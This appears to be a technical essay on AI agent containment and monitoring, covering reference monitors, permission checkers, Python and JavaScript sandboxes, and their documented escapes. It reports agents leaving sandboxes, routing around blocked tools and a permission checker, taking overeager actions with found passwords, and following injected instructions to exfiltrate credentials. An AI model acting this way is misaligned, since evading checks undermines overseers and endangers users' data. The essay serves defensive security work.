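# How platforms and programming languages limit the safety controls that can be built for AI agents

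## What a safety control needs from the software beneath it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, change files, browse the web and call other services. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, gives the model input, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. The scaffolding and the agent's own code run on a platform, which can include a programming language and its runtime, an operating system, a browser and the software that controls a graphics processor (GPU).

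People who deploy agents want containment, which limits what an agent can do, whatever it tries, and monitoring, which records or inspects what it does, during or after the act. The platform constrains both. For example, a rule such as "write only in this folder" holds only if every way of writing to the disk goes through software that can refuse the write. Some platforms provide no such check, and others provide one that the agent's own code can switch off.

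One example is an agent that repairs a software repository, the folder that holds a project's source code and history. It reads bug reports from strangers, edits code, runs the project's tests, looks things up in a browser and trains a small model on a GPU. Products roughly like this are common. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as agents that run with shell, file and network privileges on developers' machines.

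### One tool call, from text to changed file

Suppose a script for finding prime numbers crashes because a colon is missing. To fix it, the model writes a short structured request. *Text editor tool*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, shows a request for exactly this fault. It contains a command (replace), a path (primes.py), the old line, and the new line with its colon. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own", so the file doesn't change until the application reads the request and makes the edit. The application then sends the result back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

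Several layers could stop this edit. Training or instructions may lead the model to decline before it sends any request. The scaffolding, often built on an agent framework, receives the path and the text, and can compare the path with a list or ask a person or a second model. If it goes ahead, it calls a file-writing function in, say, Python, and the interpreter could refuse the call. Otherwise, the interpreter turns the function into system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the operating system's privileged core. The kernel checks the user account's permissions and any sandbox rules attached to the process. If the whole operating system runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a program called a hypervisor, the write can reach only the storage that the hypervisor has attached. A network filter doesn't affect a local edit, but it applies when the agent pushes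 the repaired code to a server or the tests download a package.

Lower layers of software have less information about what a request means, but they cover more programs. The scaffolding has the line, the file name and the user's original instruction, while the kernel receives only a path and some bytes. However, the kernel handles system calls from every program on the machine, including the test suite and any programs it starts. The scaffolding handles only the tool calls.

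An agent whose file-editing tools are blocked can still edit files through the shell (the command line). *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* (2026) reports runs of Claude Code without those tools on 45 tasks. The model used the shell instead, and its score stayed within one task of the normal runs. Monitoring shell commands is also difficult, because a command need not state plainly which files it will touch. *Tether* (2026), a design for a monitor of terminal agents, criticises earlier monitors for assuming structured calls with explicit targets.

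Anthropic runs web search and hosted code execution on its own servers, so these tool calls never pass through the user's layers. The application normally receives the result after the call has run. A developer can leave such a tool switched off but cannot inspect each call before it runs.

### Guarantees, tendencies and authority

An enforcement point is the place in a system where software allows or refuses an action. Each of the layers above can contain one, but some can provide guarantees and others only tendencies. A guarantee is a property that holds for every action the agent could take, given stated assumptions. For example, a sandbox might guarantee that no process inside it can write outside the repository, provided the kernel is correct. A tendency is a pattern measured on samples. Controls at the model layer provide only tendencies. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*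 reports that, in one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. These rates are low, but they don't guarantee that the next attempt will fail.

Every guarantee depends on some code being correct, and all of that code together is called its trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, includes its kernel, adapters and cryptographic routines in that base, among other parts, and explicitly excludes the agent, its language model and its application code. Any effective containment must make the same exclusion, because a limit that works only if the model behaves correctly will fail when the model misbehaves, which is the case the limit is meant to handle.

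How much an agent can do within its limits depends on how the platform grants authority. Ambient authority is authority that code has merely because of the process or user account it runs under. A shell command that the example agent starts on a developer's laptop can normally read the developer's cloud passwords, because it runs under the developer's account and the kernel checks the account. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Code that holds only a capability for the repository folder cannot even refer to the password file. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, partly follows the capability approach. Anthropic keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a single-session token with reduced rights, which can expire without affecting the user's own credentials.

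Ambient authority is especially dangerous when combined with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads redirect what it does. For example, a stranger with no account on a developer's machine could hide instructions in a bug report, and an agent that reads the report might carry them out using the developer's account.

### The reference monitor

The standard test for an enforcement point comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column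 for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. Operating systems still work this way. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes an access enforcement mechanism that authorises requests, such as system calls, from subjects (such as programs) to perform operations on objects (such as files).

Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that it always be invoked, and that it be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured. He reasoned that if some programs escape the check, they are part of the security apparatus, so the other two requirements apply to them as well. Smallness supports the other requirements because without it nobody can know that the check works in all cases.

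His worked example was a Honeywell computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a kind of monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and intruders in authorised exercises had repeatedly broken in. General-purpose kernels today are far larger, so it is a big assumption that the kernel beneath a safety control is secure.

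Agent products do not always put every action through their safety controls. Claude Code has a permission setting called auto mode, in which a second model, the checker, decides whether an action may proceed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous chores, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) never reached the checker. The design exempted file edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that version control makes them easy to review. When the expected command was missing, the agent achieved the same effect by editing the underlying data file directly, and so bypassed the checker without trying to evade it.

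When an agent's rules are stored in files and its job is to edit files, it could tamper with the rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an environment for scientific computing, lets agents edit the user's project folders freely but always asks before they write to their own configuration. A related weakness in Claude Code let a hostile repository run its own code, because Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up, before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic says it fixed this by waiting to read those settings until the user agrees. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a repository's settings also cannot switch on auto mode in current versions.

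The requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse rules out a language model as the sole enforcement point, because nobody has a method for analysing a large neural network's answer to every possible input. Ordinary code can be easier to verify. The policy engine in *Tether* is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the policy that its developers verify is the one that compiles into the running monitor. The proof covers only the engine and assumes that the kernel and hardware beneath it work correctly. A monitor can also sit outside the kernel. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies Anderson's requirements to cloud services by having them reject any change that does not carry the broker's credentials, so a change that the agent requests directly from the service fails.

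Even a perfect monitor, if it can only allow or refuse actions, must decide on each one when it comes up, based on what has happened so far. *Kairos* (2026) points out that such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation is already visible in that history. Whether an outgoing message is a leak often depends on where its contents came from and what the user intended. The monitor can at best approximate these, so it must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* therefore holds doubtful effects back and releases them later, which makes more rules enforceable but requires a staging area for everything held.

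### The case for bounding over supervising

Anthropic groups the risks of its agents by where the harmful action comes from. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for; for example, Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task. External attackers use prompt injection or conventional break-ins, working through files, tools and the network. Better models do not clearly reduce the risk of model misbehaviour, because they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

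The company therefore argues that limiting what an agent can do is preferable to supervising what it does. A boundary in the environment works the same whoever caused the action. For example, an agent can't leak a password that was never in its sandbox. The most persuasive evidence is an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a checker would have seen nothing anomalous, but a limit on files or outgoing traffic would have blocked the transfer.

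Evidence on human supervision also supports the argument. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, though that figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend, but neither fact easily explains the decline over a session.

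Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The more familiar figure, from March 2026, is that it catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it found. That figure is closer to a measure of real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the overeager actions came from real sessions and that the checker blocked only 0.4% of ordinary traffic.

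With a 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one of *n* overeager actions passes is 1 − 0.83ⁿ if misses are independent, which is 61% for five actions and 84% for ten. Most actions are not overeager, and *n* doesn't count those. The 17% is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Over that range, the chance for ten overeager actions could be anywhere from 61% to 97%.

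The shakier assumption is that misses are independent. If the checker still misses 17% of dangerous actions but its misses are not independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through can be anywhere from 17%, if it always misses all five or none, to 85%, if it never misses two together. Misses probably cluster. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. A checker that takes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history will probably do so again ten minutes later. If so, the typical task is safer than the 84% suggests, but in an unlucky task most of the dangerous actions get through.

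Misses can also share a cause when nobody has stated the rule being broken. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on ambiguous operations tasks. The three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. When the researchers added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. The miss rate therefore depends as much on the instructions as on the checker, and no single percentage carries over from one workload to another. Misses also vary by chance. Three passes over the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses, so an action that the checker refuses once may get through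 on a second try.

Bounding also has drawbacks. Each new thing the agent must do needs configuration, and a boundary doesn't prevent damage inside it, so an agent confined to the repository can still ruin the repository. Anthropic uses both approaches, with the checker as one layer inside a sandbox. The approaches also help each other. After Claude Code gained an operating-system sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%, which leaves people fewer decisions to make and perhaps more attention for each.

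### Four requirements for the example agent

A reasonable owner would want the repair agent to write only inside its repository, send no private data out, leave a complete record it cannot alter, and be stoppable at any time. The layers differ in how much information they receive about each event.

| Requirement | Where the event is visible | Where software can enforce the rule on every program the agent starts |
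|---|---|---|
| Writes only inside the repository | Scaffolding, for edit-tool calls; interpreter, for code it runs; kernel, for all file writes | Kernel; hypervisor, if it attaches only the repository |
| Sends no private data out | Scaffolding, for tool calls; kernel, for connections; network filter, for destinations and sometimes contents | Kernel, hypervisor or network filter can cut connections; none reliably recognises private data |
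| Leaves a complete record it cannot alter | Scaffolding, for requests and their context; kernel, for system calls; network filter, for traffic | Kernel and network filter can record; the log needs storage outside the agent's reach |
| Can always be stopped | Scaffolding, for the loop; kernel, for processes; hypervisor, for the whole machine | Kernel or hypervisor, for local work only |

The model layer is missing from the table because it offers only tendencies.

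Writing is the easiest of the four to restrict. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records a documented rule that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. If the scaffolding enforces such a rule, it restricts the edit tool, but if the kernel enforces it, it restricts the test suite as well. A folder can also contain a link that points outside it, so the software has to follow links before it checks a path.

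Keeping private data in is much harder, because it requires an information-flow policy, which governs where data may end up as well as who may read it. The repair agent has to both read the source code and use the network. An egress filter, which controls the destinations and requests that may leave a confined environment, can enforce part of such a policy. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested three coding agents behind such a filter. They tried to get past it in 5 of 90 steps, and it blocked every attempt. But data can also leak through an approved destination. Cowork's filter correctly allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, and a malicious file got the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account there. Anthropic had treated its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function reachable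 there. It now allows only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

File limits and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a compromised agent can send out any sensitive file it can read if there is no network limit, and can escape the sandbox and regain network access if there is no file limit.

No single layer holds a complete record. The scaffolding's log records the request and its context but not what a test script did after it started. The kernel's log records the script's file writes but not the reason for them. The gate in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* recorded the method and path of each request but not the body, so its log could not show what data a request carried. *Overeager Coding Agents* notes that any later verdict on the agent's conduct leaves out actions the observer missed. Containment can make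 this worse. The virtual machine that contained Cowork's agent also kept out companies' security software, and administrators now collect event logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

The scaffolding can always decline to continue the agent's loop. Auto mode does this after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, handing over to a person or ending the process if nobody is there to ask. This prevents the model's next request but may not stop a training run that the agent already started in the background. The kernel can end every process that belongs to the agent if something has kept track of them, and a hypervisor can switch off the whole guest machine, but neither can stop a job already running on someone else's server. The stop control also needs protection from the agent. On Unix-like systems, a process can by default terminate other processes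 of the same user, so an agent could terminate a supervisor that shares its account. The supervisor should therefore run under a separate account or outside the virtual machine.

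## Running an agent's code in Python

Agent frameworks are usually written in Python, largely because the machine-learning libraries they build on are Python libraries. The file edit in the previous section was a structured request for one tool, but some frameworks have the model write a short Python program that calls several tools. The AI company Hugging Face recommends this for its smolagents framework. The tutorial *Secure code execution* explains that a program can nest one call inside another, reuse a function, or keep a generated image in a variable, all of which are awkward to express as a list of tool names and arguments. Another reason is that models have seen a lot of good code in training.

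The example repair agent therefore runs two kinds of Python: throwaway scripts that the model writes, and the repository's own code, with its tests and the libraries they import. Some sandboxes can run the scripts but not the tests.

The scaffolding and the model's script normally both run on CPython, the standard Python interpreter, written mostly in C. The simplest scaffolding runs the script inside its own process, which gives the script ambient authority over everything the scaffolding can access, including its passwords and log. An in-process sandbox is meant to restrict what the script can do within that process, but such sandboxes have a poor record on CPython.

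### Why CPython cannot confine the code it runs

Almost everything in Python is an object, and a program can follow references from one object to another, such as from a value to its type or from a function to the variables of the module that defined it. Debuggers and test tools depend on this ability, called introspection. It defeats a sandbox that works by hiding dangerous functions, because code that can't use a function's name may still reach the function through other references. References in CPython therefore make poor capabilities, because code that is given one object also gets everything it can reach from that object, and those additional objects are hard to list.

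Compiled extensions are another gap. Libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch contain C or C++ code that runs with the full authority of the process, so the interpreter's rules for Python code do not restrict it. The interpreter's own C code is also a risk. The developers of PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, note that obscure code can crash CPython in many ways and that a patient attacker can turn almost any such crash into a vulnerability. The trusted computing base of an in-process sandbox is therefore the whole interpreter plus every extension it loads.

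Python was not designed to contain untrusted code. In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a user asked whether subinterpreters, which are separate Python runtimes inside one process, could serve as sandboxes. One reply explained that Python follows a "consenting adults" principle, which assumes the developer can be trusted, while JavaScript's designers expected hostile code from the start. Another participant pointed out that each subinterpreter still has the full power of the runtime, and thought that Python the language could feasibly be sandboxed, but that CPython, its standard implementation, could not be sandboxed from the inside. Several participants had tried to build a sandbox, and one said that importlib, now part of Python's standard library, came out of a failed attempt.

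One participant in the thread objected that the known escapes were fixable implementation errors, and that nobody had shown a safe sandbox to be impossible. That is fair, since no theorem rules out a safe CPython sandbox. But Anderson's panel required a mechanism small enough to analyse, and CPython's interpreter is too large to meet that requirement, however many bugs its developers have fixed. The same participant suggested building on Python's audit hooks, which report sensitive operations as they happen, but conceded that C code would limit them.

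### Three years of pysandbox

The best-documented attempt is pysandbox, which Victor Stinner described to Python's core developers in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013). In 2010 a developer called Tav published safelite.py, which hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code, and challenged the core developers to break it. It was quickly broken. Stinner thought the idea could still work with more protections, and released pysandbox 1.0 that June. A chat bot on a French Python channel used it to run code, and most of its users were hackers trying to escape the sandbox.

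The first escape came three months later. Untrusted code could alter the dictionary in which CPython keeps its built-in functions, so Stinner blocked several ordinary ways of removing entries from a dictionary, then another dictionary method that still worked. More flaws turned up seven months later. He also had to drop the time limit, because it had no effect on long-running functions written in C. In 2013 a security challenge produced two new escapes in less than a day. One could reveal the contents of any file through error messages from the built-in function that compiles source code, and the other used an error report to gain access to the trusted code's variables.

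The flaw in the compile function was decisive for Stinner. Blocking the functions that open files achieves little if unrelated functions can also reach the file system, and he did not think it acceptable to remove source lines from CPython's error messages. He had to trust all of Python's core, where a single bug could defeat the restrictions, and its two main directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. Since a line of C often compiles to several machine instructions, the core is probably larger than the supervisor that Anderson's panel had judged too large to analyse.

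Pysandbox's protections had made ordinary programming very difficult. Code in the sandbox could not delete a dictionary entry, and trusted code could not pass arbitrary objects in. He considered pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". Removing any one protection would have made the sandbox insecure. He concluded that a secure sandbox has to enclose the whole Python process, for example using seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts system calls.

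### The same pattern in smolagents

By default, smolagents runs the model's code in the local executor, an interpreter that Hugging Face built for the purpose. It imports only approved modules, stops runaway code and rejects any operation that its developers have not defined. This is a better starting point than pysandbox's, because Stinner started with all of CPython and removed things from it. However, the local executor is itself a Python program, so the values it handles are ordinary CPython objects with all their references.

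Researchers reported two escapes in 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could run any code on the host machine through modules and functions that the executor allowed. Hugging Face fixed this flaw in version 1.17.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, traces the other escape to incomplete checks on Python's double-underscore attributes, which much introspection uses. To exploit it, an attacker must use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code, which is not hard when the agent reads bug reports from strangers.

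Version 1.21.0 contained a fix for the special attributes, but NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reports that the fix was incomplete and that someone has published a working exploit. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* adds that Hugging Face did not respond to the early disclosure. It also lists a separate 2026 flaw that lets an attacker make the agent's machine send network requests.

Hugging Face's claims about the interpreter's security have become more modest. The early tutorial described it as "designed for security", though not watertight, and said that the developers had never observed any damage. A later version called it "a first layer of security". The current reference, *Python code executors*, says that the local executor restricts imports and built-in functions and has a default time limit of 30 seconds, but "is not a security sandbox". For untrusted code, it recommends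 a Docker container or the hosted services E2B, Modal and Blaxel.

Code that runs in a remote sandbox still has to send its results back to the host. Pickle, Python's format for saving objects, can execute code when a program loads it, so a compromised sandbox could attack the host through the results it returns. The remote executors therefore use the plainer JSON format unless the developer chooses otherwise.

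Developers can also undo the local executor's limits by allowing more imports. In NCC Group's *Autonomous AI agents a hidden risk in insecure smolagents CodeAgent usage*, a security consultant advises against this. The consultant thinks generated Python should handle logic, maths, text and tool calls, and that any access to a database or the internet should go through a tool with its own constraints.

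### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In May 2026 Microsoft described two critical flaws that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. One was in the Python version, where a search tool filtered records by inserting a value from the model, such as a city name, into a line of Python code and executing it. Anyone who could control that value through prompt injection could therefore insert their own code. The framework's developers had tried to prevent this by checking the line against a list of dangerous names and removing Python's built-in functions before running it, but the list had gaps, and an attacker could use introspection to work around the missing built-ins. The flaw affected agents that used the framework's in-memory data store with its default filter. Version 1.39.4 fixes it mainly by allowing only approved function calls and approved kinds of expression,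 such as comparisons and arithmetic.

Semantic Kernel can run generated Python in a cloud sandbox with its own file system, and a helper function on the host copies files out of the sandbox. The .NET flaw arose because a developer had accidentally marked this helper as a tool, which let the model call it and choose where on the host to put the file. An injected prompt could therefore plant a program on the host even though the sandbox worked correctly. Version 1.71.0 removes the marking and adds a check on the destination for developers who call the function themselves.

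Python is partly responsible for the flaw in the search tool. Microsoft calls blocklists "inherently fragile" in dynamic languages because a program can reach a forbidden operation in so many ways, and pysandbox failed for the same reason. But a search filter only has to compare a field with a value, which doesn't require executing code. Switching to .NET would not have been enough to make the tools safe. Microsoft also found that the helper for uploading files accepted any path on the host in both the Python and .NET versions, so an injected prompt could copy the host's keys into the sandbox. The .NET compiler checks types before the program runs, but a dangerous path and a harmless one are both text, so ordinary types don't distinguish them, although stricter ones could. Since the same mistake appears in both languages, the tools' design is the more likely cause. Microsoft advises treating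 every tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

### What still works, and what it costs

One solution is to keep Python but replace its interpreter. The software company Pydantic develops Monty, an interpreter for part of Python. Monty is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a script with no permissions cannot open a file or a network connection because the interpreter contains no operation that does so. When a script tries to read a file, the interpreter pauses and passes a description of the request to the host program, which controls what happens next. By default, a script gets only the time and some randomness from outside. A developer can also grant it specific functions, attributes and methods of an object, or folders, and these grants work much like capabilities.

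According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, Monty has no third-party packages, generator functions, metaclasses or custom exception classes, and much of the standard library is missing or partial. It omits network sockets, subprocesses and threads by design. It also rejects the deletion of dictionary entries, one of the restrictions that Stinner cited as proof that pysandbox was unusable. Such restrictions are less of a problem for Monty, because a model writing a twenty-line script can usually work around a missing feature if the error is clear, whereas people with existing programs can't easily do without it. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code review a release, and it found that unsupported features generally fail cleanly.

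In 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to the first person to steal a secret from a server running Monty. Hewitt (2026), in *Hack Monty*, reports that someone succeeded in under 48 hours, in a contest that drew almost 1.5 million requests. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its memory checks in blocks marked "unsafe", and Monty's unsafe code relied on certain assumptions about objects in use. A bug in the garbage collector, which reclaims memory a program no longer needs, broke those assumptions by freeing objects too early. The fix made the collector treat such objects as still in use. A second round began at the end of May and produced crashes and other bug reports but no escape, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*.

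Monty, like pysandbox, had a quick escape followed by a confident patch, but its patch corrected a memory error without restricting scripts any further. Stinner's patches removed language features because attackers could escape through them, and the next attacker could try a different feature. After Monty's patch, the developers had only a small number of unsafe blocks to re-examine. This makes the sandbox easier to analyse, although one round without an escape is evidence of a tendency and not a guarantee. The developers have since moved Monty into separate worker processes. Pydantic (2026) accepts in the notes to version 1.7.0, released on 24 November, that hostile input may always be able to crash a worker. An attacker who escaped from the interpreter would control that worker process, which by default runs on the application's machine with the application's privileges.

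The functions that a developer grants to a script also run with the host's full authority. Pydantic warns that Monty "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe", and the Semantic Kernel helper would have been just as dangerous in Monty. Granted functions can also bypass other controls. Microsoft's newer Agent Framework can run generated code in Monty, and its FIDES component labels data and enforces information-flow policies. Microsoft warns in *agent-framework-monty 1.0.0b261112* (2026) that tool calls made inside the generated code do not pass through FIDES, so checking the request to run the code does not cover them. It tells developers to keep tools that need FIDES outside Monty, and to enforce limits on destinations inside the granted functions.

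Another approach keeps CPython but compiles it to WebAssembly, an instruction format that browsers and some other programs run inside a sandbox. Pyodide does this for browsers. It supports the full language and many packages, including ones with C extensions if those extensions have been compiled to WebAssembly. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends running the model's code in the user's browser, so that malicious code cannot reach the server or other users. This works well for drawing a chart, but the repair agent needs a repository and a GPU, which are impractical to provide in a browser tab.

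Pyodide protects much less on a server, because Python code can call the JavaScript runtime around it. According to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2628*, the mcp-run-python server ran code in Pyodide without blocking this access, so the code could replace the server's other tools with malicious versions. The maintainers have archived the project and are unlikely to fix the flaw. CPython also has a build for WASI, a standard interface for WebAssembly outside the browser, which lets the program access only the folders and environment variables that the host provides. Some of Python's developers recommend this build, but it cannot use sockets, subprocesses or threads.

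PyPy's sandbox runs untrusted code in a special version of the interpreter that makes no system calls. Instead, the interpreter sends each request to a separate controller process and waits for the answer. The controller can refuse the request or return a made-up result, such as the contents of a file system that doesn't exist on the disk. This gives developers a clear place to enforce safety rules, and they mainly have to trust the controller and the software that generates PyPy's C code. But the version that PyPy documents is old and unmaintained. It was tested with Python 2, and most built-in modules don't work in it.

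The remaining option, which Stinner recommended, is to leave CPython unmodified and confine its process from outside. Every library works, but objects must be copied across the process boundary, and the kernel becomes part of the trusted computing base. Pydantic describes this approach as "working backwards", because it starts with a full machine and removes whatever looks dangerous. The criticism is reasonable for short scripts, but running a test suite requires much of a full machine anyway.

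The start-up times below come from Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives*. Pydantic has an interest in the result, and it measured Monty with a worker already running.

| Approach | What it loses | Time to a new sandbox | Code that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | Third-party packages, generator functions, much of the standard library | 0.8 ms | Monty's interpreter and the granted functions |
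| Pyodide on a server | Extensions without a WebAssembly build | 2,700 ms | The JavaScript runtime and its permission checks |
| CPython for WASI | Sockets, subprocesses, threads; extensions without their own build | 16 ms | The WebAssembly runtime |
| PyPy's sandbox | Reliable Python 3 support, most built-in modules | No figure | PyPy's code generators and the controller |
| CPython in a Docker container | No language features or libraries | 195 ms | The kernel and the container software |

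A fifth of a second is negligible next to a test suite that runs for minutes, but it matters more for a service that runs a small script for every user request.

### Guarding against accidents

The best argument for a restricted interpreter is that it can stop unwanted operations by code that isn't malicious and explain what went wrong. The *Threat Model* for Hermetic, a package that blocks sensitive operations inside a Python process, says that the package is not a security boundary and recommends it for plugins and models that behave badly without malice. For example, a library might download a file or write to the user's home folder without being asked. Hermetic stops the operation and names the function responsible, while a refusal from the kernel is usually less informative. A clear error helps a person find the fault or a model correct its script.

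Many agent failures are of this kind, including the overeager actions in the previous section. A restricted interpreter is also little hindrance if generated code does only logic, maths and tool calls, as the NCC Group consultant advises, because such code will seldom need the features that the interpreter lacks.

This reasoning is weak because it assumes that an agent without bad intentions will respect a block. Agents often look for a workaround when they are blocked, as Claude Code did when it had no editing tools. A model that knows Python well may treat a forbidden import as another error to fix, and can defeat a weak sandbox while only trying to finish its task. Under prompt injection, the agent may be following an attacker's instructions, so its good intentions can't be assumed either. For the repair agent, a restricted interpreter is therefore worth using inside an external sandbox,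 which would limit the damage if the interpreter failed, but it can't replace that sandbox.

### What Python alone can enforce

CPython alone meets none of the four requirements. Code running in it can reach the file system and the network, and can alter any log that the same process keeps in memory or has permission to rewrite. Stinner found that a time limit inside the process can fail to interrupt a long-running C function, so stopping the code reliably requires a second process.

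Monty offers better control over the scripts that it can run. If the developer grants access only to the repository folder, a script cannot write outside it, even through links that lead out of the folder. A script without a network function cannot send data anywhere itself, but its output goes back to the model, which may pass it to a tool that can. The host program handles the script's requests for files and functions, so it can keep a log of them that the script cannot change. However, even Monty depends on the operating system to stop a script. Its time and memory limits are off until a developer sets them, and the interpreter checks the time only at certain points. Pydantic therefore has the host program kill the worker process if a script overruns its limit.

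Monty cannot handle most of the repair agent's work. The repository's tests import third-party packages and start other programs, and training a model requires compiled GPU libraries. Both tasks need CPython, running in a process that the operating system confines.

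## Running an agent's code in JavaScript

JavaScript shares Monty's main advantage. The bare language has numbers, text, objects and functions, but a script can't read a disk or use a network unless the host (the program that runs it) supplies a function to do so. Browsers supply few such functions because they run code from every site a person visits. *Hardened JavaScript*, a recorded talk from Conffab, suggests it is no coincidence that people rely on JavaScript to run strangers' programs.

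Unlike a CPython function, a JavaScript function also keeps the variables it uses private unless it exposes them. For example, a script that receives a function for commenting on bug reports can call the function but cannot extract the password inside. JavaScript functions can therefore serve as capabilities.

The main weakness is that a script can reach built-in objects through ordinary ones. For example, all arrays in one environment inherit their methods from a single shared object, and a script can follow references from that object to a constructor that turns text into running code. A sandbox that runs the agent's script and the scaffolding in the same environment has to make these shared objects safe.

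### Node.js and the user's authority

Node.js, the most widely used runtime for JavaScript outside the browser, lacks most of this advantage. It runs scripts on V8, Google's engine for Chrome, and adds libraries for using files and the network and for starting other programs. Any module can import those libraries. *Security*, the project's security policy, states that code run by Node.js "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". Packages from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, get the same privileges, so the project does not count a malicious package as a vulnerability in Node.js.

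Most of a typical JavaScript program is other people's code. Van Cutsem's *Designing least authority JavaScript apps* cites a 2018 npm estimate that the average modern web application has over 1,000 modules and that 97% of its code comes from the npm registry. When the repair agent runs a JavaScript project's tests, every module that the tests import gets the agent's authority. Version 12 of npm, announced in June 2026, stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the developer approves. However, NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* points out that a module's main code runs as soon as a program imports it, so a malicious package can put its attack there instead.

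Node.js has an optional permission model, which a developer turns on with a flag at start-up. It denies the program access to files, the network, other programs, native add-ons and some smaller features unless the developer grants it. The model has restricted network access only since version 25. A refused operation produces an error that names the missing permission and the resource. An audit mode reports violations without blocking them, which helps a developer find out which permissions a test suite needs.

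Node.js' *Permissions*, the documentation for this feature, calls it a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from using resources by mistake. It offers no guarantee against malicious code, which can bypass it. Several of the documented gaps matter for agents:

- Node.js follows symbolic links out of the permitted folders. A repository from a stranger can contain such links, so the developer has to check for them first.
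- Operations on files that are already open can bypass the checks.
- The model does not restrict environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.
- Permissions apply to the whole process, so a developer can't give one package less access than another.
- A restricted process can make another Node.js process under the same user account open its debugging interface, through which an attacker might take control of it. Separate user accounts prevent this.

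The model has also had ordinary bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-21711* (2026) describes missing checks on local sockets, which let a program with no network permission communicate with other processes on the machine. Node.js' *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) fixed three more flaws. In the most serious, an error in how Node.js matched paths let a program read or write files outside its permitted folders.

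Despite the project's warning, some developers use the permission model on code they don't trust. isolated-function, a library for running JavaScript from AI agents and customers, combines the model with a separate process and limits on time and memory. The separate process is an improvement because the host can kill it. But the file and network limits still depend on the permission model, so the project's warning applies to them.

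### Deno's permissions

Deno is a newer runtime that also uses V8. A Deno program starts with no access to files, the network, environment variables or other programs, and the developer can grant access to individual folders, hosts or variables. Deno's *Security and permissions* explains that all code on the same thread has the same permissions, but a developer can move untrusted code to a worker thread that has fewer permissions.

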